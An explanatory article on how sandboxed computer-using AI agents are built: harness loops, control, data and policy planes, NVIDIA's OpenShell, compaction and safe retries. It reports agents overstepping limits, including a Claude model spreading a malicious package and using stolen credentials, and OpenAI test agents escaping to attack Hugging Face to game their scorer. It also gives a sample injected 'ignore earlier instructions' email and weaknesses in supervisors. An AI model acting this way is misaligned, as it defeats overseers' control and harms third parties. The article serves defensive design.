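# Architecture of sandboxed agents that operate a computer

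## From text replies to actions on a computer

A computer-using agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files and operate applications, usually inside an isolated computing environment. The model itself only takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so the software has to carry out the actions. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the first connections between ChatGPT and outside services, noted that language models of the time could write out helpful steps but needed a separate process to carry them out. Agents can now do much more, but this division of labour remains. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes the computer environment that OpenAI now hosts for developers, in which the model "only proposes a tool call" and separate software runs it.

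### One request, handled twice

Suppose a user wants to know which folder on a server takes up the most space. A model that can only reply with text can't check, but it can explain that `du -sh *` lists the size of everything in the current folder. The user then opens a terminal, runs the command, reads the output and decides what to do, which gives them several chances to notice if the advice is wrong.

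When the same model has access to a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, it produces a short piece of structured text instead of an explanation, such as `{"tool": "shell", "command": "du -sh *"}`. This is a tool call, text in an agreed format that a model uses to request an action. The text does nothing by itself. Another program has to recognise the format, decide whether to run the command, run it and collect the output, for instance a line showing that a folder named `logs` holds 48 gigabytes. That program adds the line to the model's input and calls the model again, and this time the model answers the question in ordinary words. If the user had asked the agent to free some space, the next tool call might have been a deletion, which the program would have handled in the same way.

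The harness is the program that calls the model, passes on its tool calls and feeds back the results. Usage of the term varies, even within Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails that a model works under, while *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses it for all the software around the model, including the loop and the tools. The model and the software that acts for it together make up the agent.

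An agent differs from an ordinary program that uses a model in that the agent's model chooses the steps. In Anthropic's example, an agent handling an expense claim transcribes the receipts, sorts them into categories and submits them through the company's system, which flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it takes steps that no programmer wrote in advance: it asks the user whether it may fetch the expense policy, reads the policy and tries again.

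A model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to send it any information it needs about the task so far. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. It holds the user's request along with the output of commands and the contents of any web page, file or email the agent opens. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this mixture by planting text in material the agent will read, written to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an email in the user's inbox might contain instructions to ignore earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to the attacker, and a vulnerable model might comply.

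The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can access. The host is the machine and operating system that the sandbox runs on, and may be a server in a data centre or the user's laptop. A long task can take hundreds of tool calls. A run's trajectory is the ordered record of the model's outputs, the tool calls, their results and any decisions to allow or refuse the calls. Investigators depend on it to work out afterwards what an agent did.

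### From calculators to hosted computers

Early tools did a single small job. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that their models often got calculations wrong. They added marked-up calculations to the training examples, and when a model later wrote a calculation in that markup, a calculator filled in the result. Two months later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave versions of the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage, or stop and answer. Any other text it wrote used up a step and had no effect.

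Nakano and colleagues also considered the risks of giving a model live access to the web. They judged the risk from their own system very low, because its browser could affect the outside world only by sending search queries and following existing links. They pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. They concluded that more capable models should require stronger evidence that such access is safe, even during training.

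In February 2023, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) presented a model that learned from a handful of examples per tool when to call a calculator, a search engine, a translation system or a calendar, and what to pass to it. In all this work, the developers fixed the list of tools beforehand. A code interpreter loosens that restriction because the model can write programs that do whatever their environment permits. OpenAI gave a first group of ChatGPT users a Python interpreter in March 2023, and every subscriber to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus got it in July (Pastis, 2023, *Wharton professor says ‘things that took me weeks to master’*). Running arbitrary code called for a sandbox, so OpenAI put the interpreter behind a firewall, with temporary disk space, a cap on resources and no internet access. OpenAI conceded that the lack of internet access made the tool less useful.

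Agents next moved from running Python to running shell commands. In August 2023, the company E2B was already offering ChatGPT users a Linux sandbox with a terminal and an internet connection, according to its own announcement, *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023). The approach spread with coding agents that work directly on a programmer's files, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, both from 2025. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, the programmer Willison (2026) concludes that an agent with Bash, the most common shell, can do almost anything a person can do by typing commands. Anthropic built Claude's own code interpreter around Bash in September 2025, and by January 2026 Willison found that ChatGPT's sandbox ran Bash too. ChatGPT's interpreter had always been able to start shell commands from a Python program, so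 the change was less abrupt than it may seem.

Much software has no command line, so in 2024 agents also began to work through the screen. Anthropic released a computer-use feature for Claude that October, and in January 2025 OpenAI's *Operator System Card* described an agent that reads screenshots and controls a cursor and keyboard. Willison noted that Claude's version required users to run a container, a kind of isolated environment, on their own hardware, while OpenAI hosted the browser that Operator used. The command-line and screen-based approaches have since merged. According to OpenAI's release notes, Codex, which began with files and commands, can now also see, click and type in Windows applications. Since March 2026, developers have also been able to rent an agent environment with a shell, a file system and restricted network access from OpenAI through its Responses API, the interface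 through which their programs call its models.

### What changes when text becomes action

A bad reply does harm only when someone acts on it. Users can check a reply first, though they miss some errors, and Nakano and colleagues already worried that citations would make answers look more authoritative than they deserved. An agent can act without that check. When OpenAI ran Operator with its safeguards off on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks, such as purchases and email management, it counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. The sample is small and the model is old, so the error rate is weak evidence about current agents.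 The kinds of error are more informative, because in a chat window each of the five would have been a draft that the user could correct.

An agent's actions also have effects that last after the conversation ends. A deleted file stays deleted, and a changed file affects whatever reads it next, including the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a growing share of what agents read at the start of a session comes from earlier sessions, in the form of saved memories, project instructions and working folders. Injected text saved in any of these is read again each time the agent starts.

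An agent's actions can also affect other systems that its sandbox can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a Claude model, in a test built around a fictional company, published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install software. In the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company unconnected to the test, and the model went on to use that company's stolen credentials.

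Anthropic separates the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The company says better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as people grant more access. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which the company would have refused to allow a year earlier. Direct supervision has decreased over the same period. Claude Code used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), from 14 August 2026 new sessions on most plans start in a mode where an automatic classifier decides on those approvals instead.

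### Four sources of harm

Companies that build agents categorise the risks slightly differently. OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by which party might be "misaligned": the user, the model or the website. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* omits malicious users and splits the model category into honest mistakes, overeager behaviour and a model with its own goals. Together, the lists give four sources of harm: mistakes, prompt injection, malicious users, and models pursuing aims that nobody responsible for them authorised.

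Agents commonly make mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy or reading more into an instruction than the user meant. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a body of code. The agent deleted branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In another incident, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

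The error can also come from the people running the agent. In the test that led to the PyPI package, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 recorded runs and found three incidents in which a model given this false description had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of runs the first search had missed.

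In prompt injection, an outsider who controls something the agent reads uses it to give the agent harmful instructions. OpenAI's testers were already using ChatGPT plugins for such attacks before the plugins launched in 2023. As agents improve, they read more sources, which gives attackers more places to plant instructions, and they gain more tools, which lets attackers do more when an attack succeeds. Checking the user's request does not reveal the attack, because the user has done nothing wrong.

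A malicious user, by contrast, directly asks the agent to do something that harms third parties, such as buy illegal goods, commit fraud or collect someone's private data. Developers train models to refuse these requests. Operator refused 97% of the tasks in OpenAI's test set of harmful tasks, but it attempted some, and real users can rephrase a request until the agent complies.

A model's own unauthorised aims are the hardest source to delimit. In describing auto mode, Anthropic reported that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. It did see overeager agents that understood the user's goal but went beyond what they were allowed to do to reach it, for example by searching configuration files for another access token after a login had failed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids guessing at ultimate goals by rating incidents for "overreach",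 meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended. Overreach differs from a mistake because the agent knows it is exceeding those limits, and a single run can pass from one to the other. In four of the test runs that Anthropic reviewed, the model Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real and carried on, in two of them after reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

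The clearest case so far occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems, some of them perhaps impossible to solve, broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. OpenAI had assigned the goal of passing the test. The agents added the aims of deceiving the scorer and breaking into another company without prompting from an attacker or malicious user.

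A deletion command looks the same whichever of the four produced it, and the harness may be unable to tell which one did. This is the main argument for limits that work without identifying the cause. Anthropic points out that if a password never enters the sandbox, nothing running there can leak it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

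## Control plane, data plane and policy plane

A limit that works whatever the cause has to be enforced somewhere the agent can't change it. Engineers therefore sort the components of an agent system by what they do, using terms from computer networking. In a router, the control plane determines the routes for traffic, and the data plane forwards packets along them. This separation lets an operator change the routes without handling the packets, and forwarding can continue for a while if the control plane stops. Cloud software later adopted the terms. In Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the control plane assigns each container to a machine.

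In an agent system, the control plane creates, configures, schedules and ends agents and sandboxes. The data plane carries the agent's commands, files, network traffic and results. The policy plane decides whether to allow an action, change it, hold it for a person's approval or refuse it. A decision takes effect only at an enforcement point, a place in the data plane that the agent cannot bypass. For example, if an agent tries to upload a file to an unknown website, a rule engine in the policy plane may refuse the upload, but a proxy in the data plane has to drop the connection.

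Before a run, the control plane gives the data plane a disk image and start-up settings, and gives the policy plane the rules for this agent. During the run, each enforcement point sends the policy plane details of the action, such as its destination and the program that requested it, and receives a verdict. Logs and status reports go to the control plane, where an operator can end the run or supply new rules. Some of this data comes from the agent, including the addresses it requests, so components outside the sandbox have to treat anything that leaves the sandbox as possibly hostile.

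An agent that could freely use the control plane could start a second sandbox with looser rules, so the control plane must be out of its reach. The rules, the software that evaluates them, the enforcement points, the real credentials and the logs must also be out of reach. By design, the agent can reach the shell, the working files and any code it writes. It can often reach the harness too, because many coding agents run in the same sandbox as their commands. A check inside such a harness, such as asking the user to confirm a command, works only if the agent can't alter the harness. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that training and injection detectors reduce the risk but provide no guarantees, so designers should treat the agent as potentially malicious and enforce policy outside its runtime.

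### What different authors call the control plane

Sources define the planes differently. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, uses "control plane" for a layer that manages agents' configuration files, checks permissions, blocks dangerous commands and keeps audit logs, much of which is policy-plane work. NVIDIA's OpenShell is a runtime that isolates and manages agents. An older version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* showed only two planes and put the policy engine in the data plane. Abdollahi and colleagues call OpenShell's gateway the control plane in one place, but elsewhere they also include the supervisor, which decides on the agent's network requests.

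These differences are mostly in labelling, but a separate policy plane makes failures easier to reason about. When the control plane fails, nobody can start a new run or change the settings of an existing one. When the policy plane fails, the enforcement points must either block every action that needs a decision or let those actions through unchecked, so a designer has to choose in advance which they do.

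### The reference monitor

The case for putting checks where a program cannot alter them is decades older than language models. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks a program's attempts to use files, devices and other resources. Anderson required that the monitor check every attempt, that programs be unable to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

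In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object, among their principles for secure design. This is difficult with agents because one shell command can start other programs that the harness never examines. A harness that searches commands for `curl`, a common download tool, will miss a Python script that opens the same connection, whereas a proxy on the sandbox's only network route catches both. One of Madatha's controls lacks complete mediation. It relies on the agent to call a helper program that records which requirement each file and test serves, and Madatha notes that people can only audit those records afterwards.

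Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs, and for refusal by default, which blocks anything that nobody has explicitly permitted. Refusal by default makes omissions easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a needed website off a list of permitted sites, a task breaks and someone complains, whereas an agent can reach a site missing from a list of forbidden ones, perhaps without anyone finding out.

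Users of coding agents rarely write such limits down. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found that fewer than 1% declared permission boundaries, compared with 33% of the files that define GitHub's automated workflows. The figure for agents is rough because it rests on 31 confirmed cases and a parser that Madatha calls fragile. It also leaves out limits that people set elsewhere, such as in the sandbox.

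### OpenShell's components

OpenShell is a working system that applies these principles. Abdollahi and colleagues describe its parts in detail because their research design, Airlock, moves several of them into a separate hardware-protected virtual machine.

| Component | What it does | Plane | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Receives users' requests, holds policies and credentials, starts and ends sandboxes | Control; also handles rule changes for the policy plane | Outside the sandbox |
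| Compute driver | Creates the sandbox and its supervisor, and cuts off the sandbox's direct network access | Control | Outside the sandbox |
| Supervisor | Decides on outgoing requests, inserts real credentials and forwards approved traffic | Policy (its policy engine) and data (its proxy) | Outside the sandbox |
| Broker | Starts the agent, intercepts its network calls and sets its file limits | Data | Inside the sandbox |
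| Sandbox | Holds the harness, its tools and any code the agent writes | Data | Contains the agent |

NVIDIA's own *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* largely matches this account. In it, the supervisor evaluates network requests, the compute driver provides an outer fence, and "sandbox runtime" appears to be the name for the broker. Older pages such as NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* differ on one important point, placing the supervisor inside the sandbox, next to the agent it was restricting.

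Red Hat (2026), which sells virtual-machine isolation for containers, pointed out in July that the supervisor and its proxy shared an operating-system kernel with the agent. An attacker who corrupted the kernel could also corrupt the checks. According to NVIDIA's current documentation, the supervisor runs outside the agent's workload. The objection still applies if the supervisor and the agent run as Docker containers on one host, because they share its kernel. OpenShell's microVM option gives the agent its own kernel.

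OpenShell comes closest to Anderson's standards in always checking network traffic, because a correctly configured sandbox has no route out except through the supervisor. NVIDIA advertises enforcement outside the agent workload, which is accurate for the network but less so for files, because the broker sets up the file limits inside the sandbox and the kernel the agent runs on applies them.

The supervisor is also not especially small. It decrypts web traffic, parses several protocols and evaluates rules, and a bug in any of these functions could let an attacker get past it. NVIDIA offers a policy prover that uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within bounds set by the operator. The prover can find a rule that grants too much, but it does not verify the supervisor's code.

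### One request from start to finish

Suppose a sales manager wants an OpenShell agent to "find the products whose sales fell this quarter and make a spreadsheet". The figures are in a company web API at `sales.example.com`. An administrator has written rules that let the agent contact its model provider and read from the sales API, and has stored an access key for each.

1. The manager creates the agent through the gateway, which checks the manager's identity with a client certificate or sign-in token. OpenShell also validates the policy and rejects, for example, one that gives the agent write access to the whole file system. The gateway logs rejected logins, with a reason such as a missing credential. If the gateway is down, the manager can't start the agent. Agents that are already running may carry on, since in NVIDIA's older description a supervisor that can't fetch new settings keeps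 the last valid ones. An operator trying to tighten a rule during the outage would therefore have to wait.

2. The compute driver creates the sandbox and the supervisor as separate runtimes and blocks every network path from the sandbox except the channel to its supervisor. With Docker, it disables the sandbox's networking altogether. If the administrator has set up a collector, OpenShell exports timing records of this work, according to NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*. A driver that fails outright leaves no sandbox for the agent to run in. A quieter failure can occur on Kubernetes, where the block depends on a network plug-in that the operator supplies. If the plug-in ignores the rules, the agent starts normally with one barrier missing.

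3. The broker checks that it is running as an ordinary user without special privileges and that the kernel supports the restrictions it needs. The supervisor confirms the boundary before it permits the launch. The broker then starts the harness under two Linux features: Landlock, which limits the files a process can open, and seccomp, which limits what a process can ask of the kernel. If the broker can't apply a mandatory set of Landlock rules, the agent doesn't start. The administrator's additional file rules are more lenient by default: the broker can skip a path it is unable to open, log a warning and continue. An administrator who wants the launch to fail instead has to change a setting.

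4. The manager's sentence reaches the harness through the gateway, and the harness sends it to the model. The model runs on the provider's servers, so the call leaves the sandbox like any other network request. The broker intercepts it and the supervisor checks it against the rules. The harness has only a placeholder for the provider's key, which the supervisor replaces with the real one. The supervisor logs the program, the destination and the rule that allowed the connection. If the supervisor crashes, the sandbox has no other way out, so the agent loses contact with its model and can't choose another step.

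5. The model returns a tool call containing a short Python script that downloads sales figures for this quarter and the last. The harness parses the call, applies any checks of its own and runs the script. OpenShell can pass on the agent's own record of its model calls and tool use, but this option is off by default, and a compromised agent could falsify what it sends. If the harness can't parse the call, it can return an error to the model for another try. If the harness crashes, the task stops.

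6. The script tries to connect to `sales.example.com`. The broker forwards the attempt to the supervisor, whose policy engine looks for a rule that matches the host, the port and the program making the connection. The supervisor then looks up the address and refuses it if it leads to certain internal destinations, such as the service from which cloud machines obtain credentials. It logs the verdict either way. An agent that took over the broker could forge requests, but in their analysis of Airlock Abdollahi and colleagues note that the supervisor treats each one as untrusted and checks it before opening a connection.

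7. With the connection approved, the supervisor decrypts the request and reads what the script is asking for. A request to read sales figures matches the rules, so the supervisor inserts the access key and forwards it. If the script tried to delete a record, the result would depend on a setting that is easy to miss. OpenShell's rules for individual web requests start in audit mode, where the supervisor logs a violation and forwards the request anyway. NVIDIA recommends this mode for testing rules before an administrator switches to enforcement. An administrator who forgets to switch has refusal by default for destinations, but not for what the agent does at a permitted one.

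8. Some of the sales are in euros, so the script also contacts an exchange-rate website that no rule mentions. The supervisor refuses the connection, and NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* gives the form of the log entry, which names the program and the destination and ends with the reason "no matching policy". The script receives an error that the harness can show to the model. OpenShell also puts the blocked request in front of an operator, who may approve it. Approval adds the website to the rules until someone destroys the sandbox, so an operator who approves too readily widens the agent's access for every later task in that sandbox.

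9. The sales service's reply travels back through the supervisor and the broker to the script, and the harness adds the script's output to the model's input. The network rules govern where requests go and do not establish whether the text that returns is safe to follow. A product description in the sales data could contain a prompt injection, and if the agent obeyed it using only permitted requests, those requests would pass. A badly built service can also repeat a request's contents in its reply, which would hand the agent the real access key that the supervisor had inserted.

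10. After several more rounds of model calls and commands, the script writes the spreadsheet to the working folder. The kernel checks the path against the Landlock rules, which by default allow writing there and in the temporary folder but not in system folders. The Landlock events that NVIDIA lists concern setting up these rules, so an investigator shouldn't expect an entry for each file the agent writes. Nothing in OpenShell checks the arithmetic. If the model compared the wrong two quarters, the agent could pass every check and still give the manager a false list of falling products. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the correctness of an agent's output from Airlock's guarantees too.

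11. The manager collects the file through the gateway. If the manager's program uses SSH, a protocol for remote logins, the gateway requires a session token that works for only one sandbox and expires after 24 hours by default. Someone who stole the token could use it until then. The administrator later deletes the sandbox, and any agent that still has work to do there stops. With Docker, the supervisor keeps its log files in temporary memory, so the administrator needs to export them before this point. Even an exported log may have gaps, because the software that writes it can drop events when the system is busy.

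## The loop that carries out the model's tool calls

In the sales example, the harness carried the task from the manager's request to the finished spreadsheet by calling the model over and over. Its core is a short loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Anthropic documents a very similar one for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the Claude Code harness. With limits on turns, time and cost, it looks roughly like this:

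```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
turns = 0, spent = 0, started = now()

repeat:
    if turns >= MAX_TURNS:            stop "turn limit"
    if spent >= MAX_COST:             stop "cost limit"
    if now() - started >= MAX_TIME:   stop "time limit"
    if length(context) > COMPACT_AT:  context = compact(context)

    reply = call_model(context)
    turns = turns + 1
    spent = spent + cost(reply)
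    add reply to context

    if reply has no tool calls:       stop "model finished"

    for each call in reply:
        if policy allows call:  result = run(call, COMMAND_TIMEOUT)
        else:                   result = "refused"
        add call.id and shorten(result) to context
```

The model gets a result for every call. If a command fails, the result is the error message, and if the policy plane refuses a call, the result is the refusal, so the model can try another approach. The harness copies each call's identifier onto its result so that the model can match results to calls when it makes several calls at once.

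### Stopping conditions and limits

The loop normally ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. That reply may be an answer, a question for the user, a refusal or text cut off at the maximum length. Anthropic's SDK reports why the model stopped writing, so a developer's program can tell some of these cases apart. The task may still be unfinished even after a normal ending.

If a developer sets no limits, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can keep the loop running for a long time. A turn limit caps the number of passes through the loop. In Anthropic's four-turn example, Claude runs a project's tests, reads two files, makes a fix and reruns the tests, and then reports success. A limit of two would have ended the run before the fix. Bolin, at OpenAI, instead uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which may include hundreds of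 tool calls.

A turn limit does not restrict how long each command runs, and neither does the time check in the outline, because it happens between passes. The harness therefore needs a separate timeout for commands. In Codex, the model can choose that timeout as one of the shell tool's settings, so a developer who wants a firm maximum has to enforce it elsewhere.

Spending can exceed a cost limit because the harness can count a reply's cost only after the reply arrives. With Anthropic's SDK, spending can exceed the limit by the cost of one reply, plus whatever subagents (helper agents started by the main agent) spend before they stop. Anthropic advises developers to set the limit low enough to allow for this.

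### OpenAI's hosted loop

Developers can run the loop themselves or let a model provider run it. OpenAI's Responses API can run it for shell commands. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the API assembles the model's context from the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and the tool instructions. If the model replies with shell commands, the API forwards them to a container, returns the output to the model and repeats until a reply contains no commands. If the model calls a tool that the developer supplied, the API passes the call to the developer's program, which has to run it.

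Codex also adds messages to the context that give the current folder, the user's shell and the folders where the agent may write. These messages help the model avoid requests that the sandbox would block, but they do not enforce any limits. Bolin notes that the sandbox these messages describe covers only Codex's own shell tool. Users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools and data to models. Codex does not sandbox those tools, so they have to enforce their own limits.

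While a command runs, the API streams its output to the model almost as soon as it appears. Based on that output, the model can wait, run something else or answer. This is useful when a command starts a web server, for example, because the command may never finish but prints a line when the server is ready.

The model can also request several commands at once, and the API can run them in parallel in separate container sessions. This saves time when the agent is searching files and fetching data, but two commands that change the same file could interfere with each other. Anthropic's SDK reduces this risk by running only read-only tools in parallel. It runs file edits and all Bash commands one at a time, as well as a developer's own tools unless the developer has marked them as read-only. A tool that changes files but is wrongly marked as read-only could still interfere with others running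 at the same time.

Some commands print far more text than the model needs. The model sets a cap for each command, for example 1,000 characters, and the API keeps the beginning and end of the output and marks the gap. The end is useful because many programs print their final error or summary there. If the important line was in the middle, the model has to look for it separately. Rerunning the command can repeat side effects, such as sending an email, so an agent does better to save long output to a file and search the file.

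### When the context window fills up

The harness resends the whole conversation on every pass, so the total text sent grows much faster than the conversation itself. If each pass adds *k* tokens (the word fragments that models process), *n* passes send *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in all. With 1,000 new tokens per pass, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 100 passes, but the harness has sent about five million.

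Providers use caching to reduce computation. If a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its computation for that part, and according to Bolin the computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the conversation's length. A small change near the start prevents most of this reuse. Codex once listed its MCP tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. When the user changes the agent's permissions during a conversation, Codex now adds a message at the end instead of editing the earlier one.

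Caching makes long conversations cheaper but does not make them fit in the context window. Harnesses make them fit through compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with something shorter. Codex users originally had to type a command to start compaction, and the model then wrote a summary that began the new context. The Responses API can now compact automatically when the conversation passes a threshold set by the developer. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, the new context contains an encrypted item holding the important earlier state, and sometimes selected parts of the old conversation.

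Compaction can lose information that the agent needs later. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive it, and recommends putting lasting rules in a project file that the harness sends with every request. With OpenAI's method, developers can't check what survived because the compacted item is encrypted. Xu and colleagues write that Codex uses compaction to handle long tasks without losing quality, but they give no measurements. A user who writes "never touch the production database" at the start of a long task is safer if the policy plane also blocks the connection.

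### Separating the harness from the sandbox

Anthropic tried two arrangements for running the harness in Managed Agents, a service launched in April 2026 in which Anthropic hosts the harness for developers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that its engineers first put the harness, the sandbox and the session (the log of every event in a run) in one container. This made the system simple to build, and the harness could edit files directly.

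If the container failed, the session was lost. If a session got stuck, the engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same. Finding the cause meant opening a shell inside the container, which often held a user's data, so in practice they couldn't debug the session. The harness was also designed to have all its working material in the same container, so customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Code the model wrote also ran in the same container as the session's credentials.

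Anthropic then moved the harness and the session log out of the container and connected the parts through a few calls:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Sends a request to a sandbox or another tool and returns text |
| `provision({resources})` | Creates a sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `getEvents()` | Reads selected parts of the log |
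| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Gives the new harness the session's log |

The sandbox or the harness can now fail without ending the run. If the sandbox fails, the `execute` call fails too, and the harness reports this to the model as a tool error. If the model retries the call, `provision` creates a new sandbox from the standard recipe. This restores only the sandbox's starting state, so files the agent wrote later are lost unless the system saved them separately. If the harness fails, `wake` starts a replacement, which reads the log through `getSession` and continues from the last event.

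The log also makes compaction less risky because it keeps the original events outside the context window, and a harness can use `getEvents` to fetch a passage that compaction removed. The harness or the model still has to detect that something is missing.

Separation also made the service respond faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start, even if the agent never ran a command. Afterwards, the model could begin as soon as a harness had read the log. The time to first token, the wait before the model starts to reply, fell by about 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile. Anthropic gave no times in seconds, and the measure doesn't include how long tasks take to finish. An agent that needs a sandbox immediately still has to wait for it, but Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the sandbox starting while the model is reasoning,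 which would shorten the wait.

OpenAI made the same separation in its Agents SDK that April. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) explains that if a container fails or expires, the SDK can restore the agent's state in a new one and continue from the last checkpoint. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* distinguishes among the saved state of the harness (such as the conversation and pending approvals), the information needed to reconnect to an existing sandbox, and a snapshot of files for starting a new one. If a developer saves only the files, a half-finished spreadsheet will survive without any record of why the agent was making it.

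In September 2026, OpenAI began hosting the Codex harness for developers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), developers can run the sandbox with OpenAI, on their own infrastructure or with another company, or go without one if the agent only answers questions or calls outside services. But separating these components creates new points of failure. OpenAI's *Architecture* warns that if the developer's program for handling a tool is unavailable, the agent can be left waiting for the result.

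### The case for one sandbox

Many agents still run entirely inside their sandbox, as the OpenShell agent in the sales example does. Chase (2026), of the agent-software company LangChain, lists two advantages of this arrangement: it matches how developers run agents on their own machines, and it ties the agent closely to its environment. The company Mendral considers it workable for an agent with a single user, and OpenAI calls it convenient for prototypes. A single environment is also simpler for the model, which doesn't have to decide where to send each command. Anthropic began with one container partly because its earlier models couldn't manage several.

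Convenience matters less as runs get longer and credentials get more valuable, but the security argument doesn't weaken in the same way. Red Hat argues that the harness belongs inside a sandbox too because nobody can fully trust it. An external harness still has to parse the model's replies and the output of possibly hostile programs. An attacker who exploits a bug in that code gains access to a machine that may hold session logs and connections to other systems.

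Red Hat's argument supports restricting the harness, but the harness doesn't have to share a sandbox with the agent's commands. A developer can give each its own isolated environment, so that a command can't alter the harness and a compromised harness can't reach everything else. This takes more work to build, which may not be worthwhile for a short task on one person's files.

Letting a provider host the harness has its own drawbacks. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Managed Agents to Simplify AI Agent Deployment*, Weilun Chen, a company founder, objects that Managed Agents ties developers to Anthropic's software and its format for recording runs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service doesn't qualify for the company's zero-data-retention terms or its agreement covering US health data, because it has to store conversations and sandbox state on Anthropic's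 servers. Customers can keep the sandbox on their own infrastructure, but the session history stays on Anthropic's servers.

### A payment with an unknown outcome

A log saved outside the sandbox doesn't show whether an action that was under way when the sandbox failed was completed. Suppose an agent is paying a supplier's invoice for €2,000. The model requests a command that sends the payment, and the harness passes it to the sandbox. The payment service pays the supplier, but the sandbox crashes before the command can return a result.

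The log now contains a tool call and an error saying that the sandbox is gone. It would contain the same error if the sandbox had crashed before sending anything. The right response depends on which of these happened:

| State of the payment when the sandbox died | Never retry | Plain retry | Retry with the same request key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request never sent | Supplier unpaid | Paid once | Paid once |
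| Payment made, report lost | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid once |
| Request still being processed | Paid once | Paid twice | Paid once |

A request key, also called an idempotency key, is a unique value that identifies one intended action. The harness might create the key `inv-1042-7f3a` and send it with the payment request. The payment service stores the key with the outcome. When the replacement sandbox sends the request again with the same key, the service finds the earlier payment and returns its saved result without paying again. If the first sandbox died before sending anything, the service has no record of the key and makes the payment. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes this method for Stripe's payment service.

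According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe compares a retry with the original request and returns an error if the parameters differ, so an agent can't accidentally reuse an idempotency key for another amount. If the original request is still running, the retry can conflict with it, and the client has to try again later. Stripe can delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key would start a new payment. In *Advanced error handling*, Stripe therefore tells clients that have no answer within 24 hours to stop retrying and find out what happened to the original request.

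The key also has to survive the crash. If a script inside the sandbox generates it at random, the key disappears with the sandbox. The model can't reliably keep it either. A post on tianpan.co (2026) points out that a model that requests a payment again is making a new decision and has no stored variable holding the old key. The harness can write the key to the session log before the first attempt, so that a replacement harness can find it there.

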